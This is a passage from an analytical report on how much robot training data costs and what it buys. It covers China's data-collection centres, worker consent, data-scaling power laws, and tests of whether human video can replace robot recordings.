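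At $40 an hour, 100,000 years of teleoperation would cost about $35 billion. It would also need many more robots than video does. Collecting it all in one year would take about 365,000 robots, each recording eight hours a day for 300 days. China shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, roughly eight in ten worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). Developers can use simpler arms, which are cheaper and easier to make, but manufacturers still have to build them before recording can start.

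The cost of the data depends mostly on how much is needed. CAICT cites a forecast that a ChatGPT-like breakthrough in robotics would need 1.1 trillion tokens. If each robot did two useful hours a day, 21,200 robots could record them in a year. That is about 12.7 million hours, or roughly $500 million of teleoperation at the large-operation price, which a single well-funded company could afford. The forecast borrows its scaling assumptions from language models, and nobody has established that they hold for robots. But the difference between $500 million and $35 billion comes entirely from what each side assumes robots need to learn.

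### China's training centres

China is testing how far public money can speed up collection. Its "training grounds" are halls fitted out as kitchens, shops and production lines, where staff record tasks and developers test robots. The country had at least 30 at the end of 2025, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. CAICT counted more than 70 by the end of June 2026, with another 46 planned or under construction. The number has clearly grown fast, although outlets don't all count the same kind of facility. A national plan launched in June requires each province to choose at least 20 priority uses for robots and create places to train them, Xinhua reports.

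The work is repetitive and takes a lot of staff. Nearly 200 instructors train about 100 robots at a centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district, according to Humanoid Guide's *Inside China's largest humanoid robot training centre*. At a centre in Hubei that cost 200 million yuan ($29 million), a manager said staff may have to repeat an action tens of thousands of times (Emirates 24|7's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race*). At 275 yuan an hour, 200 million yuan would pay for about 730,000 hours of teleoperation at an established site.

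Building more centres has so far been easier than collecting more good data. Zhang (2026) reports in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* that another Beijing centre, with more than 150 robots, has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data. That is about 200 hours per robot, or 25 eight-hour days. Some robots may have arrived recently, and the centre may have discarded many recordings, but even so, this is not much data from so many machines.

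National figures suggest the same problem. CAICT puts the daily output of a training ground at hundreds to thousands of hours. Seventy of them producing 200 hours a day, 25 days a month, would make 350,000 hours a month. Yet Guan and Zhang's *数据短缺,具身智能遭遇“成长的烦恼”* ("Short of data, embodied AI has 'growing pains'") quotes an estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 hours for the whole industry. Many sites must be producing well below that daily rate, or recording a lot that doesn't count as high-quality data. CAICT itself lists limited real output among the sector's problems, and it had little reason to exaggerate them, since it wrote the report with a Shanghai humanoid robot company.

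The same estimate puts demand from developers worldwide at 1.2 million hours. If they need that amount only once, the industry could supply it in four or five months. If they need it every month, output would have to rise at least fourfold. Either way, 1.2 million hours is about a seven-hundredth of Goldberg's total of 100,000 years, so today's customers aren't trying to buy anything close to that much.

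Many centres also record the same things. CAICT found that 86% of those with published details include factory scenes. More than 60% cover at least three industries, and 44% of these have the same combination of factory, home and shop. Local governments have an incentive to cover many industries, because they hope to attract robot companies as well as gather data. A second model kitchen adds hours to the national total, but less variety than a second real kitchen would, especially if staff follow similar instructions in both model kitchens.

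Sharing data would reduce the waste, but robots differ in their joints, sensors and software, and their data comes in incompatible formats. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says in *Embodied AI* that a lack of standards makes datasets hard to share. Even a published dataset can be unreliable. Alibaba's Qwen team checked RoboMIND, the Beijing centre's open dataset, which has been downloaded more than 20 million times. According to CAICT, in 81% of the recordings from one type of arm, the commands didn't match the arm's movements well enough. A model trained on such recordings would learn to associate commands with the wrong movements.

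More than 40 organisations have drafted a standard for dataset quality, which was due to take effect on 1 November 2026. It may help future recordings more than existing ones, because nobody can go back and measure movements the equipment missed. Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026) cites problems like these to argue that money alone can't solve data collection. That goes a little too far, since money can pay for better equipment, checking and software, although spending on floor space and robots doesn't automatically provide them.

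Shared centres can clearly help small companies by lowering the cost of training data. The founder of a robot firm in Hangzhou told Xinhua that data for a single use could previously cost tens of millions of yuan, and that the local centre now provides everything in one place. As a tenant, he has reason to praise the centre, but ten companies sharing a set of robots can plausibly keep them busier than one company could alone.

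### Who will record, and on what terms

Large-scale collection also depends on people agreeing to be filmed. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a factory in southern India. She had worn a camera three times before the reporter told her the video would train robots. She works six days a week for $90 a month, less than 40 cents an hour. Some workers receive hourly pay for recording, but many, like her, do as the factory tells them. Astha Kapoor, who studies technology's effects on people, called the practice "exploitation of labor". In April, a video of rows of textile workers in headsets caused a public outcry in India.

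Collecting data this way is cheap partly because nobody asks the workers for consent, so today's price is a poor guide to the cost of collecting a hundred times as much. Workers who know that the recordings may help replace them could refuse or ask for more money. Disputes can also arise when workers are paid directly. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava and Sigamany, 2026) reports that vendors recording for the American staffing company Instawork complained that their pay kept changing.

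Employers can also refuse. A data supplier in Dongguan said some factory owners are reluctant because they expect the cameras to slow their workers down (Scroll.in). Footage can also reveal a factory's production methods, and it can show co-workers and passers-by who never agreed to appear, which Shao raises as a concern about Memories.ai's gig workers. Developers can blur faces and cut sensitive scenes, but this adds cost and leaves less usable footage. Memories.ai is still aiming for 10 million hours by March 2027, and it collected its first million in a month, so privacy hasn't yet reduced the total much.

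Some collectors avoid bystanders by building their own rooms. Objectways, a data company in the same Indian city as Kirubakaran's factory, has fitted out one floor as a three-bedroom house, where a woman films herself chopping onions. A staged house is easier to control than a stranger's home, but it lacks the variety that makes real homes worth recording.

A company also can't collect all its data where wages are lowest. Most of Objectways' clients for household video are in the United States, and it also pays Americans to film their chores. One of its employees explained that many Indian households, for example, eat from stainless steel plates, so a robot that learned its grip from their recordings might break an American family's ceramic ones. If developers had to pay $15 an hour to reach enough American homes, 877 million hours would cost about $13 billion, compared with $2.5 billion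 at Index's estimated rate.

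## How much improvement each added hour of data buys

Ten times as many people can record ten times as much data, but a robot trained on it will rarely make ten times fewer mistakes. Researchers often describe the return on data with a power law, in which multiplying the data by a given factor always divides the error by the same factor. Generalist uses a simple version to predict a model's error on a task after post-training:

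L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the validation error, which measures how far the model's predicted actions are from a person's in recordings left out of training. D is the amount of pretraining data, which Generalist counts in recorded action sequences. D_c, a fitted constant, is the amount of data at which the formula gives an error of 1. The exponent α, also fitted, determines how quickly the error falls as the data grows.

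To halve the error, a developer has to multiply the data by 2^(1/α). The exponents in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| α | Data needed to halve the error | Error left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 32% |
| 0.3 | About 10 times as much | 50% |
| 0.1 | About 1,000 times as much | 79% |

The formula implies that one more hour of data lowers the error by about αL/D, so the benefit of each added hour shrinks faster than the dataset grows. If α is 0.3, adding an hour to 500,000 hours (the size of Generalist's collection in April 2026) lowers the error about 1/160 as much as adding an hour to 10,000 (the size of π0's).

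### What Generalist measured

Generalist reported the power law when it announced its GEN-0 models in November 2025. It pretrained models on subsets of its 270,000 hours of recordings, then post-trained each one on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16. For one set, which includes buttoning and hanging up clothes, the company used the fitted curve to predict the error after pretraining on a billion recorded sequences.

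The improvement carried over to real robots. In blind comparisons, models with more pretraining completed more tasks on average, even when post-training used only 5.6 hours of task recordings. The best models combined the full pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task recordings, about 100 times as many, and reached 99% success in certain cases. Broad pretraining data therefore reduced the need for task recordings but didn't remove it. Different people made the pretraining and task recordings in different places, so overlap between them can't explain the improvement.

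Models also had to be large enough to benefit from more data. Those with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pretraining, while those with 6 billion kept improving and those with 7 billion did better still. A company that pays for more recordings may therefore have to pay for a larger model and the computing to train and run it.

Generalist's comparison of eight pretraining datasets from three suppliers shows that the choice of data matters. On dexterous tasks, the worst dataset led to an error only 4.6% higher than the best, but making up that difference with more data could still be expensive. It would take 57% more data if α were 0.1, though only 16% more if α were 0.3. Generalist concludes that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the company doesn't list the datasets' sizes.

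Mixing datasets also had unexpected effects. Training on a mix of two kinds of recording from one supplier led to a higher error than training on either kind alone, but did better than either on a second measure. Generalist thinks models with this pattern may respond better to later trial-and-error training.

### Curves from other groups

Other groups have also found smooth curves, but with a different formula. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of egocentric video and tested how well they predicted people's hand movements in other videos. The results fit L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D almost perfectly, where L is the prediction error and D is the amount of video in thousands of hours. (The paper defines D in hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours.) Each doubling of the data reduces the error by about 0.002, so it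 falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. A power law through those two points would have an exponent of about 0.16.

This line must flatten before it reaches zero error, at about 3 million hours, because video alone always leaves some error. Memories.ai plans to collect 10 million hours, well past that point, which could show where the line flattens.

*Motus2* (2026) reports the same kind of line for 2,000 to 20,000 hours of stereo video of people, as does *IronMind* (2026) for 250 to 10,000 hours of pretraining data. In the *IronMind* tests, the extra data evidently helped the model more with reaching than with gripping. The 40-fold increase raised the predicted movements' progress towards their target from 15% to 45%, but reduced the error in how far the fingers opened only from 20.0 to 15.7 millimetres.

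AgiBot's *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) measured completed tasks instead of prediction errors. It trained models on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data and gave each model ten attempts at each of 100 short tasks on real robots. The objects and scenes were new, and the models had no extra training for the tests. On the main robot, the success rate rose from 17.1% to 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1% as the data increased.

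A hundred times as much data cut the failure rate by about a third, from 82.9% to 55.9%, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of 0.086. At that pace, halving the remaining failures would take about 100 million hours of data. The last increase in data brought better returns than the earlier ones, and at its pace, halving them would take about 3.4 million hours. Four dataset sizes are too few to show which estimate is more accurate.

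The experiment may also understate the value of data. Even the 300-hour model started from components pretrained on more than 30,000 hours, which probably reduced its disadvantage. The team limited the computing used to train each model, so the one with the most data may not have learned all it could from its recordings.

### New places and repeated demonstrations

The value of an added hour depends heavily on what people record. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran over 15,000 trials on a real robot. They mainly studied two tasks, pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In separate experiments they varied the objects, the places, or both, and in each experiment they also varied the number of demonstrations.

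In the experiment that varied both the place and the object, the researchers recorded about 110 usable demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each. They trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these place-object pairs and tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers gave each step of the task up to three points without knowing which model they were scoring.

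Lin and colleagues fitted a power law, Y = βX^(−α), where Y is the gap between a model's average score and a perfect score of 1, X is the number of objects, places or object-place pairs, and β is the predicted gap when X = 1. Fitting this formula to their published scores gives values of α between 0.47 and 0.84. For the mouse task with new places and objects, α is about 0.68, so halving the gap takes about 2.8 times as many pairs. The curve predicts a score of 0.99 with 1,191 pairs, but that is 37 times as many as the team tested, so the prediction could easily be wrong.

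More demonstrations in the same places helped much less. With about 890 demonstrations from eight pairs, the mouse task's average score was 0.56. With the same number spread over 32 pairs, it was 0.87. Recording four times as many demonstrations in those 32 pairs raised it only to 0.92. In another experiment, the pouring score was 0.78 with 800 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400.

They therefore recommend about 50 demonstrations per pair for tasks of this difficulty, collected in as many different places as possible. Four people following this advice recorded enough data in one afternoon for two more tasks, folding a towel once and unplugging a charger. In new places, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding the towel and 90% of attempts at unplugging the charger.

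These results suggest that simple tasks need far less data than Goldberg's 877 million hours. If the four people worked for four hours and recorded 1,600 demonstrations of each task, each person recorded about 200 an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 300 hours to record 50 demonstrations for each of 1,191 pairs. The video that Zheng and colleagues used covers 6,015 tasks. If each needed 300 hours, and learning one task didn't help with any other, the total would be 1.8 million hours. The real total could be much higher, because many tasks are harder than these, a score of 0.99 includes partial credit, and visiting 1,191 places takes time.

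Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, also found that a wider range of objects helped more than repeated demonstrations. They trained robots to throw away rubbish and fetch drinks, using between 1 and 16 types of object. Power laws with exponents of 0.76 and 0.72 fitted the results reasonably well, but curves that level off fitted better. Having only five dataset sizes makes it hard to choose between the formulas. The score also rewards speed, so a slow robot could complete every task without getting a perfect score. But if the curve does level off, predictions such as the 1,191 pairs will be too optimistic.

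Comparing skills that have different amounts of data can exaggerate the benefit of more data. In the AgiBot results, skills with ten times as many hours in the *GE-Act 2.0* data had about seven times the odds of success (successes divided by failures). For example, the robots failed all 240 attempts to work a zip, a skill with only 16 hours of data. But each tenfold increase in the whole dataset, with roughly the same mix of skills, only about doubled the overall odds. Much of the sevenfold difference may therefore have another cause, such as people recording more of the skills that are easy for robots.

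A developer can also train on the same recordings again, which costs computing but no labour. *Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robot company Astribot, applies a formula from research on language models:

D′ = U + U·R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of times the model repeats it, and D′ is the amount of new data that would have been equally useful. The fitted constant R\* determines how quickly repetition loses its value. If R\* were 5, five repetitions would be worth about 3.2 extra copies of the dataset, and no number of repetitions would be worth more than 5. The formula's predictions closely matched the losses in Astribot's three tests. Extra training can therefore only partly make up for a shortage of recordings.

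Recording in a new place usually costs more than recording more demonstrations in the same one, because someone has to travel or recruit another household. In the mouse task the extra cost was probably worth it, since adding demonstrations with the same eight pairs gave no further benefit after about 400. A company that records only where it is cheap may collect many hours of data that barely improve its robots.

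### When parts fit tightly

Factory robots often work in a familiar place with familiar objects but have little room for error. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in simulation with more than 100 training runs. The robot inserted a peg into a hole, stacked slender blocks or rolled a ball through a target. For each tolerance (the amount of error allowed), the study fitted a power law relating the failure rate to the number of demonstrations.

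The exponents fell as the tolerances tightened. For the peg, α was 0.72 with 10 millimetres of clearance but only 0.19 with 4 millimetres. For the narrowest blocks, it was 0.06. Raising a robot's success rate from 90% to 99.9% means cutting its failures a hundredfold. With an exponent of 0.72, that takes about 600 times as many demonstrations, which is expensive but conceivable for a short task. With an exponent of 0.19, it takes about 30 billion times as many, so a company would have to find another way to improve the robot.

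Xu and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a chosen success rate:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

P is the tolerance, m and n are fitted constants, and c is the limit of the system's precision. As P approaches c, the number of demonstrations, N, grows without bound. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. Tightening the tolerance from 5 to 4 millimetres multiplies N by nearly as much as tightening it from 10 to 5. If going from 10 to 5 took ten times as much data, going from 4 to 3 would take about 6,000 times as much.

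The limit depended on the robot's cameras and on how consistent the demonstrations were. Without a camera on the robot's wrist, it rose to 3.85 millimetres. In the original demonstrations, the program controlling the robot made small corrections at the edge of the hole, so similar camera images led to different actions. When the researchers replaced these demonstrations with direct insertions, the limit fell to 1.27 millimetres. Direct insertion worked only about half the time at 5 millimetres, but the researchers trained the robot only on the successes.

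The limits are uncertain because the researchers tested no clearance below 4 millimetres and ran no experiments on real robots. The falling exponents are better evidence because they come from tests at each tolerance. They also fit RoboDojo's poor results on precise tasks.

### From smaller errors to finished tasks

Even a reliable law for prediction error doesn't directly show how many tasks a robot will finish. Suppose a grasp works if the gripper lands within 5 millimetres of the right spot, and its misses follow a normal distribution. The table shows what happens each time the typical miss (the standard deviation) halves, which cuts the average squared error to a quarter.

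| Typical miss | One grasp succeeds | Ten grasps in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 38% | Almost never |
| 5 mm | 68% | 2% |
| 2.5 mm | 95% | 63% |
| 1.25 mm | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The error falls steadily, but success at the ten-grasp task stays close to zero and then rises suddenly. Real misses are less regular than this, so the last row is too optimistic. Still, the *GE-Act 2.0* tests show a similar jump: AgiBot's main robot never straightened an object after training on up to 5,000 hours of data, but succeeded in 30% of attempts after 30,000.

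Task performance can therefore improve much more than the prediction error does. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the error fell by 37% as the data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, while the average task score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. Koetsier reported a sixfold rise in success at chores at Figure, but Figure's prediction error need not have fallen sixfold.

Prediction error can also fall without any benefit to the robot's owner. It is averaged over every recorded moment, including the many when the gripper is only moving through the air. A model can become more accurate in those moments and still close the gripper too early. Lin and colleagues compared two ways of training the same model, and the one with the lower prediction error (0.0049 against 0.006) scored worse on the robot (0.72 against 0.90). In one of their experiments, lower error went with higher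 scores almost perfectly, but in another the error rose at a point where the robot improved. They use prediction error mainly to spot models with obvious problems.

More data can make a robot worse if the labels are poor. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), robots succeeded in 58% of attempts after pretraining on 1,000 hours of human video labelled with hand movements, 75% after 3,000 hours and only 55% after 5,000. When a model labelled the video using movement codes it had learned itself, the rates were 63%, 80% and 85%. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so chance may explain part of the fall from 75% to 55%, but probably not all of it. A company that used only the first set of labels would have wrongly concluded that the last 2,000 hours of video were worthless.

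### What ten times the money buys

Suppose teleoperation costs $40 an hour and a company spends $4 million a year on it, which pays for 100,000 hours. With ten times the budget and the same cost per hour, it could collect those 100,000 hours in about five weeks, or a million hours over the whole year. Collecting a million hours would reduce the error by a factor of 10^α, which is about 2 if α is 0.3. Halving the error again within a year would cost $400 million, and a third halving would cost $4 billion.

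Whether the benefit is "proportional" to the money therefore depends on what people measure. Those who think money can speed up robotics usually measure the time needed to reach a fixed target. Generalist, for instance, uses its curve to work out how much data a model needs to reach a given error. A company that knows this amount can reach it in a tenth of the time with ten times the budget.

People who warn of diminishing returns are concerned with how much a robot improves for each extra dollar. Xu and colleagues mean this when they write that for precise work "data is not all you need". By this measure, improvement is proportional to spending only if the exponent α is 1, and every measured exponent is lower.

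Goldberg is a sceptic, but his calculation also uses a fixed target. He and Generalist therefore disagree mainly about how much data robots need and whether the available recordings contain the right information.

The two measures are compatible, but which matters more in practice depends on the exponent α. If α is 0.5, a company needs four times the data to halve its error, and a larger budget can bring the date much closer. If α is 0.1, it needs about 1,000 times the data. A tenfold budget still cuts the wait to a tenth, but a 1,000-year wait would still be 100 years long.

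The next table compares some of the measured results. The exponents for *GE-Act 2.0* and Zheng and colleagues come from comparing results on each study's smallest and largest datasets, and the others come from fitted curves.

| Result | What grew | α | Increase needed to halve it | Left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to a perfect score, throwing away rubbish (Wu and colleagues) | Types of object | 0.76 | 2.5 times | 17% |
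| Gap to a perfect score, placing a mouse (Lin and colleagues) | Places and objects | 0.68 | 2.8 times | 21% |
| Failures, peg with 10 mm clearance (Xu and colleagues) | Demonstrations | 0.72 | 2.6 times | 19% |
| Failures, peg with 4 mm clearance (Xu and colleagues) | Demonstrations | 0.19 | 38 times | 65% |
| Error in predicting hand movements (Zheng and colleagues) | Hours of video | 0.16 | About 80 times | 70% |
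| Failures across 100 tasks (*GE-Act 2.0*) | Hours of data | 0.086 | Over 3,000 times | 82% |

The rows measure different things, so their exponents aren't directly comparable. But the three high exponents come from single tasks with generous tolerances, and two of them come from adding new objects or places. The low exponents come from precise work or from enlarging a broad dataset. A company can therefore expect a good return from recording one simple task in many homes, and a much poorer return from adding hours to a broad dataset.

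Part of a larger budget can go to better sensors instead of more hours of data. In the simulated peg task, adding a wrist camera lowered the precision limit by 1.5 millimetres. The camera only has to be bought once for each robot. If the fitted limit is right, no number of demonstrations without the camera would have been enough for a peg with 3 millimetres of clearance.

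## Whether human recordings and web knowledge can replace robot data

The largest datasets grew so quickly because their makers recorded people instead of robots. Whether money can bring reliable robots sooner therefore depends on how much a robot can learn from recordings of people's hands. If a developer needed robot recordings only for the last few hours of training, it could buy almost all of its other data at the price of video.

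Tests published since late 2025 suggest that human recordings can replace most of the broad robot data used in pretraining. Human recordings haven't replaced the robot recordings of the specific task used at the end of training, and the evidence for them is weakest for tasks that depend on how hard the robot presses.

### From a hand to a gripper

A human hand has five fingers and a soft palm, while many robots have a gripper with two stiff jaws. People can roll a pen between their fingertips, which such a gripper can't do. Robot arms also bend in different places, so they can't always follow the path a person's wrist took. On camera, a hand and sleeve look nothing like a metal arm, so a model may treat the two as unrelated scenes. Video also lacks the actions that imitation learning needs, so someone has to infer them from the footage.

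Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write that early methods avoided this problem by using human video only to train the part of a network that interprets images. The network learned movements from robot data. Later methods trained models to predict something simpler than an action, such as where points on an object would move. Others edited the pictures to put a robot in the person's place, or changed the robot to move more like a person. Physical Intelligence, in its summary of this research, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), says that such adjustments make transfer easier but tend to work in fewer situations.

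Recording people with wearable or hand-held grippers removes much of the difference between human and robot data from the start. But the grippers get in the way of natural work, so Kareer and colleagues preferred bare hands and cameras.

Their method estimates the pose (position and orientation) of each hand. The person being recorded wears a camera on the head and, in some recordings, one on each wrist. Software calculates how the head camera moved and locates points on both hands in three dimensions. It then derives a single pose for each hand from the palm, middle finger and ring finger, as if the hand were a gripper. If T₀ is the hand's pose now and Tᵢ its pose i steps later, the action is T₀⁻¹Tᵢ, the movement from the first pose to the second. A hand and a gripper that both move five centimetres forward therefore have the same action, even though their joints move differently.

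Kareer and colleagues left the hand's opening and closing out of the human data because it is hard to tell from video how far a hand has opened around an object. The model learned when to grip from robot recordings alone.

### Physical Intelligence's four tests

Kareer and colleagues collected 14 hours of human recordings for four tests. In each test, the robot recordings covered a similar task but lacked something the human recordings showed. They trained π0.5 on equal parts human and robot recordings, and compared it with a version trained on the robot recordings alone.

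| Test | In the robot recordings | Only in the human recordings | Robot data alone | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | Other homes | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | Other homes | The test home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Rubbish and tableware | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

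The first two rows give the share of attempts that succeeded. The table-clearing row gives a score for objects put in the right place, and the last row gives the robot's accuracy in sorting eggs. Without human recordings, the robot put the eggs into the two cartons at random, so its 57% accuracy is little better than chance. In a fifth task, putting tools in the right compartments of a toolbox and latching the lid, human recordings raised the progress score by 59 percentage points.

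Physical Intelligence describes the overall gain as roughly twofold. That fits the spice rack and dresser tests, but the score for clearing the table rose by only a fifth. The spice rack and dresser tests were also easier than cleaning a stranger's home, because people had spent three hours demonstrating the task where the robot would do it. They repeated each task on purpose and kept their hands in view of the camera. A sewing worker with a head camera does neither, so an hour of ordinary working video may be less useful than an hour of these demonstrations.

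Human recordings helped only if the model had already learned from a wide range of robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models pretrained on none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of their robot data, measured by its variety of scenes and tasks. With none or a quarter, adding human recordings didn't help. With half, the recordings still didn't help on the dresser task, and may have made the robot worse at it. With three-quarters or more, the gains were clear, and adding data from other types of robot increased them.

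In the egg test, adding robot pretraining data alone stopped helping after about 60% of the data, because none of it showed how to sort. With the human recordings included, performance kept rising as more robot data was added, because the robot data helped the model learn from the recordings.

Kareer and colleagues attribute this to the model representing human and robot images in similar ways. A network turns each image into a list of numbers. In models with little pretraining, the lists for human and robot images fell into separate groups, but in broadly pretrained models they overlapped. If a hand near an egg and a gripper near an egg produce similar numbers, the model can apply what it learned from one to the other. The overlap and the gains grew together, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

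They also compared human recordings with a similar amount of data from the test robot itself. The human recordings were nearly as good for the eggs and the dresser, but much worse for clearing the table, where human data alone scored 25% and the robot's own data scored 65%. About seven and a half hours of recordings from a different robot arm also improved table clearing, but less than the test robot's data did. In these experiments, human recordings were about as useful as recordings from another type of robot, and cheaper to make.

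### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure used far more human data and no robot pretraining. Its Helix 2.5 model started from random parameters and learned first from Index, a collection of videos that people upload through the company's app. Figure then trained a separate version for each of three chores, using recordings of those chores made somewhere other than the test homes. In September 2026 it tested these versions in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

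The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed. Figure gave no partial credit and allowed one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. A trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. The sofas and beds belonged to the homes, but Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding, after checking that none appeared in its recordings of the chores. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* ("Helix 2.5, a humanoid model that did housework in 30 homes it had never seen"), copied these results from Figure's chart.

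| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Many reports give 9% for the model without Index because Figure's text does, but the counts in Figure's chart come to 8.3%. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) ("Figure sends a robot empty-handed into strangers' homes for the first time") reports that the robot, the model design and the recordings of the chores were the same with and without Index, and that the evaluation was blind. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large, even though trials in the same home aren't fully independent.

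The improvement per item was smaller than these totals suggest. If the robot's success with each towel was independent of the others, a 62% chance of folding all four implies about an 89% chance of folding each one, compared with 54% without Index. For the 14 toys, the same calculation gives 94% per toy, compared with 81%. Index therefore cut failures per item by about two-thirds to three-quarters, but a robot that fails with one towel in nine is still far from reliable.

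The model without Index had no pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show whether Index is better or worse than robot data or a web-trained model. Figure says that no test chore made up more than 1.90% of Index, but 1.90% of a million hours of video would be 19,000 hours, nearly twice as much as all of π0's robot recordings. The robot was tested on familiar chores in homes and with objects that were new to it.

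Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with its previous model, Helix 02, which had learned the same chore from data collected at the test site. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate across 30 homes with half as much data on the task. Index may not explain all of the improvement, because the two models also differed in other ways, with Helix 02 starting from a web-trained model. But a company that doesn't have to collect data in each customer's home avoids a cost that would grow with every sale.

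Figure pretrained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the fourth getting eight times as much as the first. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next action. The errors of the first three models predicted the fourth's to within 0.54% of the total change, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes to test its robots' housework"). This is good evidence that human video improves a robot's predictions at a steady rate over that range. It doesn't show how much data would raise the share of chores finished from 56% to 99%, because the experiment measured only prediction error.

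极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) ("Figure AI claims to have found a scaling law for robots, but its peers say it doesn't generalise at all") reports criticism from two other roboticists. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, objected that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and that the robot failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, argued that the results prove imitation learning can't generalise.

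Zhao's point is fair. His own company reports folding 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, which is much better than Figure's estimated 89% per towel, though the tests differed in other ways. Ensslen goes too far in counting any failure in a new home as a failure to generalise. The robot had never been in these homes, yet it succeeded at least once in each and did far better with Index than without it. The results don't show generalisation to new chores, or to homes less orderly than a rental. The article's author thought the test homes still looked like 30 well-lit show homes.

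The robot was also slow in places. In one of Figure's videos, it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) ("Figure's new model does zero-shot housework in 30 unfamiliar homes"). In another video, it missed its first grasp of a toy and tried again from a different angle.

### One hour of robot data

Generalist's GEN-1, announced in April 2026, comes closest to replacing robot data without giving up reliability. Its base model was trained only on data from people wearing pincers, so the final hour or so of robot data for each task had to cover the robot's body as well as the task. Generalist compared GEN-1 with the earlier GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

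| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The robots also worked for long periods without help, packing more than 1,800 blocks in a row, servicing over 200 vacuums and folding 86 t-shirts. If Generalist didn't pick out its best runs, these results put the failure rate below about 0.2% for blocks, but only below about 3.4% for shirts. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0 and π0.

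The step from no pretraining to GEN-0 is cleaner evidence for human recordings than the step from GEN-0 to GEN-1. For GEN-1, besides more data, Generalist added computing power, better training methods, corrections from people, trial-and-error learning on the task and new techniques for running the model. It doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so we can't tell from these results how far below 99% the robot would have been with human recordings alone.

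Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried haven't reached a 99% success rate, and that others would need even higher success rates or speeds to be useful. It also warns that the model sometimes improvises, for example by shaking a bag to settle its contents. This can rescue a task, but the customer may not want it. The long runs repeated one task many times, so they are evidence of reliability in a workplace, not in unfamiliar homes. Generalist further increased the amount of data and the size of the model for the successor, GEN-1.5, according to 极客公园.

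If an hour of robot data per task were enough everywhere, collecting it would no longer be a serious obstacle. An hour for each of the 6,015 tasks in Zheng and colleagues' video would be less robot data than π0's developers collected, and would cost roughly $240,000 at $40 an hour. But GEN-1 reached 99% with an hour per task only on a handful of tasks in familiar settings, while Figure's robots reached 56% in unfamiliar homes. A household robot needs GEN-1's reliability in homes it hasn't seen before.

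NVIDIA's research on first-person video uses a similar sequence. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on human video, then added a short middle stage of training on matching tasks performed by people and a robot, so that the model could connect a hand's movements with the robot's. Their robots have fingers, which makes this connection more useful but harder to learn than with a two-jawed gripper.

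Figure, Generalist and Zheng's team all began with human recordings, which seems to contradict the finding that such recordings are useless without broad robot pretraining. The amount of data may explain the difference. Fourteen hours of video can't teach a model much about movement in general, so Physical Intelligence's model had to learn that from robots. Generalist's collection is more than 30,000 times as large. The human and robot bodies were also more alike, since Figure and NVIDIA used robots with hands, and the people recording for Generalist wore pincers. Someone could test whether the amount of data or the similarity of the bodies matters more by pretraining a model on a collection as large as Index and trying it on an ordinary two-jawed arm.

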